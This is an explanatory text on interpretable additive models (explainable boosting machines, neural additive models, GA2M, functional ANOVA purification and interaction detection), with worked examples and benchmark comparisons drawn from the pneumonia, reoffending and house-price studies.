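An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from decision trees that each use a single feature. It cycles through the features, each time fitting a shallow tree to the current errors and adding a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. Backfitting recomputes a feature's whole curve at each visit, while boosting makes small changes to it over many rounds. The finished curve is a step function, so it can jump where a spline would change smoothly. The software repeats the fit on random resamples of the data and averages the results, and modellers use the spread between repeats as an error bar.

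Small steps also split an effect between features that move together. If each visit adds 1% of the tree's output, the size curve in the last example ends up with about 50.3% of the 200-euro difference and the location curve with about 49.7%, so both charts show an effect. To fit a plain GAM with the InterpretML software, the user has to set the number of interactions to zero, as *BAM* did for its comparison with ordinary GAMs. Otherwise the software also adds pairwise terms, which depend on two features jointly.

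*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network for each curve. Each network receives one feature and returns one number, and the model adds up the numbers. Training adjusts all the networks at once. Because each network has only one input, a plot of its output against that input describes that part of the model exactly.

Standard networks produced curves that were too smooth for this purpose. Agarwal and colleagues made a test dataset with 100 input values, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a positive label. A network with 1,024 standard hidden units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data. They therefore designed a unit that computes h(x) = σ(e^w × (x − b)), where σ is a simple nonlinear function and w and b are learned numbers. The slope grows exponentially with w, so a modest change in w can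 produce a very steep step. Networks of these units fitted the test data much better, although on real data they need strong regularisation to avoid fitting noise. Neural additive models also have an advantage over trees, because a modeller can train them as components of a larger network.

Neural basis models reduce the cost. Any spline is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, simple curves that the modeller chooses in advance. A neural basis model learns the basis functions instead, using one network that all the features share:

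fⱼ(x) = aⱼ₁h₁(x) + aⱼ₂h₂(x) + … + aⱼₖhₖ(x)

Only the weights a differ between features. One of the architectures that Agarwal and colleagues used has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which gives 6,401 parameters per feature. A dataset with 3,956 features would therefore need about 25 million parameters. With 100 shared functions and the same hidden layers, the total would be about 400,000. All the curves are then built from the same 100 functions, but each still depends only on its own feature.

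### What a user of the curves can predict

All these models are additive, so they keep full separability on the scale of the sum, though not on the probability scale if the link is log-odds. They are less predictable, because the user has to consult a chart to see how a change in a feature affects the score. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the score for age is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50. It reaches zero at about 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and levels off at around 90. Ten extra years add nothing at the age of 30, but the four years from 82 to 86 add 0.15. The user could not infer the rise after 66 from the flat stretch before 50. The scores are log-odds, so the user also has to convert them to probabilities. For a patient whose other scores are average, being 86 rather than under 50 raises the predicted risk of death from about 8% to about 14%.

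A modeller can recover part of the lost predictability by forcing a curve to only rise or only fall. The user then knows the direction of every change without looking at the chart. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists this constraint as a repair for the age curve, which dips above 100 where there are very few patients.

### The asthma term in the pneumonia model

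The best-known use of a GAM's separability followed a failure in a large mid-1990s project, which Caruana and colleagues describe. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

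Another method in the project, which learned readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. In his talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) said the risk was also lower because people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a model that used this pattern to decide who can go home would deny asthmatics the treatment that was keeping them alive.

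The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to remove it. They still rejected the networks and used logistic regression, because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks might contain. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models to one of the project's datasets. It describes 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, using 46 features from the medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. A plain GAM reached an AUC of 0.854, and adding ten pairwise terms raised it to 0.858. Logistic regression reached 0.843, random forests 0.846 and boosted trees 0.849.

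The asthma pattern appeared again. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two heights, and the height for patients with asthma was lower. Caruana and colleagues say an expert can repair this by deleting the term, which is the same as setting its weight to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern.

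In a plain GAM, asthma affects the prediction only through the difference between the two heights. The repair therefore changes every asthmatic's log-odds by the same amount and leaves all the other terms unchanged. If asthma also appeared in a pairwise term, the expert would have to edit that term too. The logistic regression of the 1990s had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and changing one weight would have corrected it, so the repair does not depend on having curves. The curves improve accuracy and show patterns that a straight line cannot.

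Separability doesn't determine the right value for the edited term. Neither do the data, which contain no record of how these asthmatics would have fared without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues describe the repair but do not measure its effect on predictions or patients. The repair also has to be made after training, because if they had dropped the asthma feature and refitted the model, correlated features such as wheezing could have taken over part of its effect. Whether the term needs repair depends on the model's purpose. In his 2022 talk, Caruana called the unedited model correct for insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the care they normally receive.

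### How accurate additive models are

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. The papers reported that the network was better on 27% of the datasets and the GAM on 19%. They reported no difference on 9% and gave no clear verdict on 46%. The review then analysed the reported scores with a statistical model that allows for several datasets coming from the same paper, and found no consistent advantage for either kind of model on any of the three most common accuracy measures. On AUC, networks had once done slightly better on large datasets and GAMs better on small ones, but neither difference was significant in recent years.

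This is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. At the model's reference settings, the GAM's typical prediction error could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.64 to 1.93 times the network's. The networks were also small, and where papers reported their depth, 70% of the datasets involved only one hidden layer. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven features.

Agarwal and colleagues compared additive models with larger networks and with XGBoost, a popular system of boosted trees that can combine features.

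| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC, higher is better) | Credit card fraud (AUC, higher is better) | California house prices (error, lower is better) | Credit scores (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
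| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

Additive models did about as well as the deep network on the two yes-or-no outcomes. On house prices, the neural additive model achieved 70% of the network's improvement over linear regression, but its error was 14% higher than the network's.

Larger benchmarks show a clearer gap. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. A tuned explainable boosting machine scored 1292, against 1532 for LightGBM, another system of boosted trees, and 1569 for the best neural network in the comparison. The network's lead of 277 points means it should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 83% of datasets. Explainable boosting machines include pairwise terms by default, so a plain GAM would probably score lower.

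The best methods have since moved further ahead. In the October 2026 standings in *TabAbax* (2026), neural networks pretrained for tabular data hold the top places, and a tuned LightGBM ensemble ranks only 25th of 99 methods. On a second benchmark, with 142 datasets, untuned linear models came last of 41 methods, which included no additive models with curves.

Additive models do well among interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead at predicting categories.

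Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model from splines with a term for every pair of features. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. Versions with only single-feature curves did worse in their trials.

They also tested the model on cases from a region of the inputs that they had removed from the training data. On 18 of 22 datasets, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM. The median advantage was 0.12 in the share of variance explained. The researchers started with 40 datasets but left out those on which both models failed or both succeeded easily. So additive models may predict relatively well in regions missing from their training data, even though their users can't infer a curve's shape there from its shape elsewhere.

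A modeller can easily check how much accuracy an additive model loses on their own data. Boosted trees that split only once form a GAM, while deeper trees can combine features, so the difference in accuracy between the two shows roughly how much interactions would add. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, ran both versions on ten classification datasets, and both averaged an AUC of 0.866. But the scores differed on some datasets, including one from intensive care where the deeper trees scored 0.847 and the single-split trees 0.835.

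### Correlated features trade effects

In the example of the invented flats, two features that always move together can divide an effect between them in any proportion. Strong but imperfect correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. Chang and colleagues trained two explainable boosting machines to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. One was standard and the other was greedy, meaning that it always extended whichever curve reduced the error most. Their overall prediction losses differed by only 0.5%, but the standard model had a visible effect of race, while the greedy model's race curve was almost flat. Someone who saw only the greedy model might conclude that race played no part in its predictions, although correlated features could be carrying the same information.

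Explainable boosting machines visit every feature in turn, which keeps the strongest feature from absorbing the effects of the others and reveals effects that would otherwise stay hidden. On a scale from 0 to about 50, where higher values mean that a model spreads its predictions over more features, the standard version averaged 20.4 across the ten datasets and the greedy version 16.2. But the split between two correlated curves depends partly on the order and size of the steps. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge whether the standard or the greedy version is closer to the true causes.

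Another approach is to penalise correlation between the curves' outputs during training. If two features always move together, this penalty is zero only when one of the curves is flat. The model then looks tidier but hides one of the effects, which is the same flaw the greedy model has.

A modeller can detect the problem by removing one feature, fitting the model again and checking which curves change. In the Florida data, removing race from the standard model increased the loss by only 0.1%, so the other features could largely make up for its absence. When curves can make up for one another like this, the user should read their sum. In the flats example, the total difference between small central and large distant flats is 200 euros however the two curves divide it.

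### Missing interactions distort the curves

A GAM has only one curve per feature, so if a feature's true effect depends on another feature, the curve blends the different effects. In the rent example with an interaction, ten extra square metres added 100 euros near the centre and 60 euros farther out. If a sample contains only these two distances, area is independent of distance, and three quarters of the flats are near the centre, a GAM will estimate about 90 euros. If only a quarter are near the centre, it will estimate about 70. Neither figure is right for any flat, and the curve changes with the mix of flats in the sample even though the housing market is the same.

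When the interacting features are also correlated, a curve can even point the wrong way. Suppose the true output is x₁ × x₂. This product is equal to

x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

If the true output is x₁x₂, it can be written as x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the data, the last term is close to zero, and an additive model can fit the output with the first two terms alone. Its curve for x₁ is then U-shaped. If x₂ is 1 and x₁ rises from −2 to −1, the true output rises by 1, but the model's output falls by 1.5. Such errors barely affect the model's accuracy on the available data, because that data contains almost no cases like this.

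The problem appears in real data on California house prices, where Agarwal and colleagues report that the longitude curve jumps around the positions of San Francisco and Los Angeles. In an additive model, a jump at the longitude of Los Angeles raises the predicted price of every house at that longitude, including those in the desert far to the north. The latitude curve can't cancel the jump in one place without changing the predictions for all other houses at that latitude. This probably explains part of the additive models' larger error on this dataset.

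A missing interaction can make prediction errors mostly positive for some combinations of two features and mostly negative for others. The usual remedy is to add pairwise terms. In the model of the pneumonia data, one such term made the predicted risk from cancer highest for the youngest patients, while for patients without cancer the predicted risk rose with age. A single age curve would have blended these opposite trends. Pairwise terms can matter for reading the model even when they add little accuracy. Ten of them raised the AUC on the pneumonia data by only 0.003.

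### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even the choice of fitting method can change the charts. Chang and colleagues fitted additive models to the Florida data with several methods and obtained similar accuracy but conflicting curves. The predicted risk of reoffending rose strongly with length of stay in a spline model, but was nearly flat in a model that penalises jumps between neighbouring values.

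Data on intensive-care patients produced similar disagreements. Staff had often not measured the ratio of blood oxygen to supplied oxygen in healthier patients, and the dataset used the average, 332, for the missing values. The boosted trees accurately showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly that value. The splines couldn't drop so suddenly, so they bent between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk there. But when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from smooth curves, boosted trees added jumps that the true blood pressure curve did not have. On a version of the intensive-care data, Agarwal and colleagues' steep and standard units gave visibly different curves but nearly identical AUCs of about 0.829.

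To find the most trustworthy method, Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from five kinds of known curve and measured how closely each method recovered the curves. They scored each method by its worst result, on a scale from 0 for the worst method on a dataset to 100 for the best. The highest average was 53.8, so no method was close to the best in every case.

Error bars from resampling show how much a curve would vary with a different sample, but they don't reveal errors that a method makes in every sample, such as smoothing away a jump. Fitting the curve with two or three different methods is a better check. A pattern that appears in all the fits is less likely to be an artefact of one method. If it appears in only one, it needs an explanation from outside the data, such as the missing measurements above.

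Where there are no cases, the data don't constrain the curve, so the methods can produce different ones. The pneumonia data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120, because staff had coded normal rates as zero, but the curve still has a value throughout that range. Dimitriadis and colleagues found strong bends in some of their curves where they had no data. Caruana and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both recommend displaying the density of the data with each curve. This shows users which parts of the curve to ignore, though it doesn't correct them.

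*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) treats the variety of equally accurate GAMs as a chance to choose the one that best suits a particular user. This may make the charts easier to read. But being easy to read doesn't make a curve closer to the truth, and two users with different charts could come away with different beliefs about the same data.

### More charts than anyone can read

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 compared with 0.784. But the data had 3,956 features, and the finished model had 4,456 terms. Each chart is as easy to read as one in a small model, but there are too many for anyone to check them all for another term like the one for asthma.

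Their remedy is to sort the terms by importance. For the model as a whole, they suggest combining several measures, such as how much the AUC drops without a term and the largest contribution the term makes for any patient. Sorting is simpler for a single patient, because each term contributes one number, and a doctor can make sense of the resulting list. For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays, and the next two from large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

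However, the six largest contributions for this patient add up to only about 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and getting from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes about 5. The six charts therefore account for only about 30% of the increase. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and they estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for one patient. Checking an individual prediction is therefore laborious but possible. Sorting the terms for each patient doesn't help much with finding faults in the whole model, because a dangerous term may matter only for patients whom nobody has examined.

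A model that uses fewer features needs fewer charts, but it can be less accurate for small groups. On census data for predicting high incomes, Chang and colleagues found that the greedy boosting machine had a 5% higher loss overall than the standard one, and a 19% higher loss for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. Features that improve predictions for only a few people add little to average accuracy, so a procedure that selects features by their average benefit tends to drop them first.

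## Finding interactions and adding them as separate terms

Before adding a term for features that interact, a modeller needs to know which features those are and how much the additive model misses. A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show how to measure this. Suppose its outputs are:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 9 |

Raising x₁ adds 2 when x₂ is 0 and 6 when x₂ is 1. The gap between these effects is the mixed difference, 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4.

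If the four combinations are equally common, the mean output is 3.5. The average is 1.5 when x₁ is 0 and 5.5 when x₁ is 1, so the main effect of x₁ is −2 or +2. The main effect of x₂ is likewise −2.5 or +2.5. The mean and the main effects add up to −1, 3, 4 and 8, while the true outputs are 0, 2, 3 and 9. The interaction is the true output minus this sum, which is +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they differ. The variances of the two main effects and the interaction are 4, 6.25 and 1, so the interaction accounts for 8.9% of the total variance of 11.25.

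These figures depend on how often each combination occurs. Suppose the features are independent and x₁ is still 1 in half of cases, but x₂ is 1 in 80% of cases.

| Part of the output | All combinations equally common | x₂ = 1 in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | 5 |
| Main effect of x₁ (at 0, at 1) | −2, +2 | −2.6, +2.6 |
| Main effect of x₂ (at 0, at 1) | −2.5, +2.5 | −4, +1 |
| Interaction when x₂ = 0 (x₁ at 0, at 1) | +1, −1 | +1.6, −1.6 |
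| Interaction when x₂ = 1 (x₁ at 0, at 1) | −1, +1 | −0.4, +0.4 |
| Interaction's share of the variance | 8.9% | 5.6% |

The function and its mixed difference are the same in both columns. But the main effect of x₁ is an average of the effects 2 and 6, and more cases now have the larger one, so the gap between the main effect's two values grows from 4 to 5.2.

### Functional ANOVA and purification

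Statisticians call this way of splitting a function functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. For any number of features it has the form

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + terms for three or more features.

Without a further rule, the split is not unique. Two formulas that both reproduce the example table are:

2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4 × (1 if both features are 1)

6x₁ + 7x₂ − 4 × (1 if at least one feature is 1)

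The upper formula suggests that the features have modest effects and reinforce each other, while the lower one suggests that they have strong effects that partly duplicate each other. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* uses "and" and "or" in this way to show that models with contradictory charts can be the same function.

Functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity with the convention that an interaction term may contain nothing that a smaller set of its features could explain. In a two-way table, this means that every row and column of the interaction must average zero when cells are weighted by their frequency. Only one split meets this condition if every combination of values occurs.

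Purification turns any other split into this one without changing any predictions. For a pairwise term in table form, the algorithm subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature, then does the same for the columns. In the upper formula, for example, the interaction table is zero except for a 4 where both features are 1. We assume here that all combinations are equally common.

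1. The row for x₁ = 1 averages 2. Subtracting this leaves −2 and +2 in the row, and the main effect of x₁ at 1 rises from 2 to 4.
2. The columns now average −1 and +1. Subtracting these leaves +1 where the features agree and −1 where they differ. The main effect of x₂ becomes −1 at 0 and 4 at 1.
3. Centring the main effects gives ±2 and ±2.5, as before.

With unequal frequencies, the algorithm has to repeat the steps, but the amount still to be moved at least halves each time. For larger models, it begins with the terms that have the most features, so anything in a triple that a pair can explain moves to the pair, and then to the main effects if possible. The algorithm is exact for models made of steps, including tree ensembles. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) uses another method that also works for smooth terms. It fits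 an additive model to the outputs of the pairwise term, subtracts that model from the term, and adds the model's two curves to the main effects.

Purification can change a reader's conclusions considerably. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, many main effects in boosted trees fitted to the Florida reoffending data had the opposite sign from those in other models. The models agreed much better after purification. For California house prices, the unpurified term for latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. Purification corrected this by moving the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the main effects.

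The convention can also change how we judge a learning method. An earlier study generated data from several formulas to test whether random forests can detect interactions, and the results looked discouraging. After purification, the interactions were equally strong in every formula that had one, but the main effects were three times as strong in one formula as in another. The forests had simply done better where the main effects were stronger.

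A modeller still has to decide which frequencies to use. The population frequencies are the right ones, but nobody knows them exactly, and the data give poor estimates in sparse regions. In a model of deaths in intensive care, changing the assumed frequencies changed the purified curve for blood urea nitrogen near a value of 50. Anyone who publishes main effects from a model with interactions should therefore state which frequencies they used.

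Functional ANOVA also does not always give the simplest description. Hu and colleagues use the example |x₁| × x₂. If both features are independent and symmetric around zero, the decomposition has a straight line in x₂, no main effect for x₁, and an interaction. The original formula is easier to understand, which is one argument for models that multiply effects.

### A test for any trained model

Mixed differences make it possible to measure interactions in a model without looking inside it. The test only needs the model's outputs for chosen inputs:

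1. Shuffle the values of each feature separately across the dataset, which makes the features independent. Draw two inputs, x and x′.
2. Choose a feature i and swap its value between the two inputs, which gives two new ones.
3. Compute D = f(x) + f(x′) − f(x with feature i from x′) − f(x′ with feature i from x).
4. Repeat for a few thousand pairs of inputs. Average D² and divide by four times the variance of the outputs.

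The result is the share of the variance that comes from terms in which feature i interacts with other features. It is zero if the feature is separable. The division by four is needed because everything in D cancels except four uncorrelated copies of the interaction. In the example table, D is 4 or −4 when the inputs differ in both features, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average of D² is therefore 4, the interaction variance is 1, and the share is again 8.9%.

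Adding up the shares of all the features and halving the sum gives one figure for the whole model. If all interactions are pairwise, this figure is the share of variance that is not additive, because the sum counts each pair twice. The sum counts interactions among three or more features at least three times, so halving it still overcounts them, and the figure is in general an upper limit. An exact figure needs no further model runs. The covariance between f(x) and f(x′ with feature i from x) estimates the variance of feature i's main effect, and subtracting all the main-effect variances from the total variance leaves the non-additive part.

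One can test a pair of features by swapping each separately and holding the rest fixed at their values in x. For a classifier, the tester should state whether the outputs are probabilities or log-odds, since interactions depend on the scale.

Shuffling can produce combinations that never occur, such as a tiny flat with five bedrooms, and a trained model's output for these may be arbitrary. To avoid this, a tester can instead fit an additive model to the trained model's outputs on real inputs and report the share of variance it leaves unexplained. Suppose the two features in the example are both 0 in 40% of cases and both 1 in another 40%, and each of the other two combinations occurs in 10%. The best additive model then leaves 3.8% of the variance unexplained, while the shuffled test still gives 8.9%. The lower figure is relevant to judging how much accuracy an additive model would lose on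 similar cases, and the higher one to predicting the effect of changing one feature.

### How common explanations hide interactions

Two popular methods summarise a trained model one feature at a time. Partial dependence is the average output when one feature is fixed and the others vary as they do in the data:

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = average of f(xⱼ, X₋ⱼ) over the other features X₋ⱼ.

In the example table, x₁ adds either 2 or 6 to the output. With equal frequencies, its partial dependence rises from 1.5 to 5.5, so a reader would conclude that it adds 4. Opposite effects can even cancel. If the output is x₁ × x₂ and each feature is −1 or +1 equally often, both partial dependence plots are flat, although the features determine the output entirely. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, explain that partial dependence shows the constant plus the main effect and carries no information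 about any interaction.

Partial dependence can still reveal an interaction if it is computed for two features together. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) describes Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, which measures the strength of the interaction. After centring all three functions, one subtracts the two single-feature functions from the joint one and compares the size of the remainder with that of the joint function. The square of the statistic is 8.9% in the example. Like the shuffled test, the H-statistic uses unrealistic combinations of feature values and can report false interactions where data are scarce.

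Shapley values divide one prediction among its features. They come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who cooperated. Revealing the feature values one by one can change the expected output at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

When both features in the example are 1, the expected output is 3.5 before either is known, 5.5 if only x₁ is known, 6 if only x₂ is known, and 9 when both are known. Revealing x₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. The Shapley value of x₂ is 3, and the two values add up to the rise from 3.5 to 9.

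The same numbers follow from functional ANOVA. Each feature receives its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, which gives 2 + 1/2 for x₁ and 2.5 + 1/2 for x₂. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses this rule to compute exact Shapley values for shallow tree ensembles. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) builds Shapley values the same way for categorical features, and its values match those of the SHAP method when the features are independent.

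A list of Shapley values doesn't show which part of each value came from an interaction, because the shares are mixed together. When x₂ is 0 instead of 1, the Shapley value for x₁ = 1 falls from 2.5 to 1.5. A reader might notice this difference by comparing many cases, but couldn't see it in a single explanation.

A feature's main effect and its share of an interaction can also cancel. Suppose the outputs are 4 and 2 for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 when x₂ is 0, and 0 and 6 when x₂ is 1, with all four combinations equally frequent. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the main effect of x₁ is +1 and the interaction is −2. The Shapley value of x₁ is its main effect plus half the interaction, or 1 − 2/2 = 0, even though changing x₁ to 0 would double the output from 2 to 4. Liu and Hiabu warn that a value of zero does not mean that a feature is irrelevant to a prediction.

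Even without cancellation, Shapley values can mislead someone who wants to know what changing a feature would do. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with independent features that average zero. When all three features are 1, each has a Shapley value of 1, but a small change in x₂ or x₃ affects the output twice as much as the same change in x₁. When features are correlated, Shapley values can also mix interaction effects with information that the features duplicate, according to *InstaSHAP* (2025).

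### Adding pairwise terms

A model that states its interactions openly avoids these problems. Lou and colleagues proposed GA²M, a generalised additive model with selected pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pairwise term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. Explainable boosting machines are the best-known software for such models.

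Fitting a full term for every candidate pair would take too long, so Lou and colleagues choose pairs with a quick ranking method called FAST. They first fit all the single-feature curves and compute the remaining errors. For each pair, FAST splits both features into a low and a high part, giving four quadrants. It then predicts the average error in each quadrant. It tries every position for the two cuts and scores the pair by the largest reduction in squared error. In the example table, the errors left by the best additive model are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the four quadrants capture them completely. The modeller then keeps the highest-ranked pairs and fits their terms to the errors without changing the single-feature curves.

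On ten datasets, adding pairwise terms to the additive model reduced its error by an average of 16% for numerical predictions and 19% for classification. Random forests, which can use interactions of any order, had errors 17% and 21% lower than the additive model's. The gains from pairwise terms varied greatly, with the error rate falling from 17.8% to 8.6% in letter recognition but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a physics dataset.

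Some of these models had as many as 1,000 pairwise terms, far more than anyone would read. On a telecommunications dataset, where 1,000 pairs included most of the possible ones, choosing them at random worked nearly as well as FAST. The additive model's error of 21.6 fell to 11.4 with random pairs and to 10.6 with FAST. On a dataset with 5,000 features, random pairs achieved only about 40% of the improvement that FAST did. Careful selection therefore matters most when a model can include only a small fraction of the possible pairs, which is the case for any readable model.

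FAST is quick but can make mistakes. On artificial data with 10,000 cases and 11 true interactions, it ranked ten of them at the top in about ten seconds, including the time to build the additive model. The most accurate alternative took almost a week. With 100 features and many interactions, FAST needed a million cases or more to rank the interactions reasonably well. Correlation also causes false positives, because a feature that closely follows another can seem to have the same interactions. Lou and colleagues found that the weight of one such false pair shrank quickly when they fitted it together with the true pair.

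Hu and colleagues found more serious failures in simulations with 30 features, 20 of which had a correlation of 0.5 with one another. In one simulation, FAST missed two of the eight true pairs because false pairs that resembled the strongest interactions ranked above them. In another, it missed two wave-shaped interactions, whose peaks and troughs largely average out within each quadrant.

Their own method replaces the quadrants with small trees with curves in their branches. After fitting the pairs, it returns to the main effects and then ranks the pairs again. In the simulation with eight true pairs, the two that the first ranking had missed ranked highest in the second round. With 500,000 cases of the wave-shaped data, its mean squared error was 0.271, against 0.461 for an explainable boosting machine. Random noise made 0.25 the lowest possible error. The advantage was much smaller on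 a million real mortgages, where its AUC was 0.856, against 0.853 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.861 for XGBoost.

Some methods narrow the search by using a heredity rule, so they consider a pair only if at least one of its features has a main effect in the model. GAMI-Net, an additive neural network that Hu and colleagues tested, has such a rule. The rule saves time, but it would exclude the product of two features that are each −1 or +1 equally often, where both main effects are zero and the features affect the output only through their interaction.

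### Penalising large interactions in a network

A modeller can let a neural network find the groups of interacting features while limiting their size, instead of choosing pairs before fitting them. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018) first checked whether ordinary networks keep separate interactions apart by training them on the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. With common penalties on large weights, units in the first hidden layer mostly handled one product each. In the second layer, nearly every unit that carried one of the products combined all four features.

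The network's function can still be correct despite this mixing. If the network reproduces the target accurately, x₁ and x₃ have a mixed difference close to zero and the output is separable between the two pairs, but a reader can't see this from the connections.

NIT makes the separation visible by dividing the network into blocks, 20 in the experiments, whose outputs are added together. Each block has a gate for every feature, a learned number close to 0 or 1 that decides whether the feature can enter. The number of open gates is the block's interaction order. During training, the network minimises its prediction error plus

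max(largest order − K, 0) + λ × (average order of the blocks in use).

The first part of the penalty discourages any block from using more than K features, and the second favours small blocks in general. Once the largest block has settled at K features or fewer, the researchers fix the gates and continue training without the penalty. With K = 2 the result is a GA²M. Larger values of K allow interactions among three or more features.

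| Model | California house prices (error) | Bike rentals (error) | Return to intensive care (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Additive model | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GA²M | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| NIT, at most 2 features per block | 0.448 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| NIT, at most 4 features per block | 0.43 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.435 | 0.243 | 0.685 |
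| Ordinary neural network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.771 |

The errors on the bike data are in standard deviations of the outcome, so their squares give the unexplained share of the variance. This share is about 30% for the additive model, 10% with pairs, 7% with triples, 6% with groups of four and 5% for the ordinary network. Most of what the additive model misses here is therefore pairwise interactions. In the intensive-care data, interactions of any order add almost nothing. One version of the NIT model for those data consists of six curves and four heat maps.

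The approach is much less useful for images. NIT needed blocks with up to 20 pixel inputs to match an ordinary network at telling cats from deer. Such a model is formally a sum of separate terms, but nobody can plot or memorise a function of 20 inputs. The training procedure also isn't guaranteed to find the true groups, and it gets slower with more features or blocks.

### Choosing terms with larger models

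Two more recent studies try to make selection more accurate or reduce the computation it needs. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, take their candidates from TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. This is a large network trained in advance on many artificial datasets so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Their method, TabDistill, hides different combinations of features from TabPFN and uses the changes in its output to identify groups of up to three features that interact. It does this for every case in the dataset, and the groups it finds most often become terms in an explainable boosting machine.

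The researchers compared nine selection methods, seven of them variants of their own, on 79 small datasets. They ranked the methods on each dataset, with 1 as the best. For numerical predictions with a single interaction term, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82, compared with 3.56 for FAST and 6.71 for RuleFit, which extracts rules from trees. With eight terms, the average ranks were 4.23 for TabDistill, 4.91 for FAST and 4.71 for RuleFit. For classification, TabDistill's advantage was consistent in accuracy but not in AUC, where FAST had the better average rank with five or six terms.

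TabDistill therefore seems most useful for models with very few interactions, which are also the easiest to read. But ranks don't show how large the gains were, and part of the advantage may come from allowing triples, since one triple can replace several pairs. In a model of used car prices, for instance, TabDistill selected latitude, longitude and model type as a group, because prices varied with location differently for sport models. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, and so at most 36 pairs, so the experiments don't show how well the method would choose among hundreds.

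*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to handle larger numbers of features. A neural additive model with a small network for every pair of features ran out of memory with more than about 100 features. The paper's version fixes the number of networks in advance and learns which features go into each one. At the start of training, each network input is a weighted mixture of all the features. Training gradually shifts the weight in each mixture onto a single feature, so the finished networks have only one or two features as inputs and a reader can plot them.

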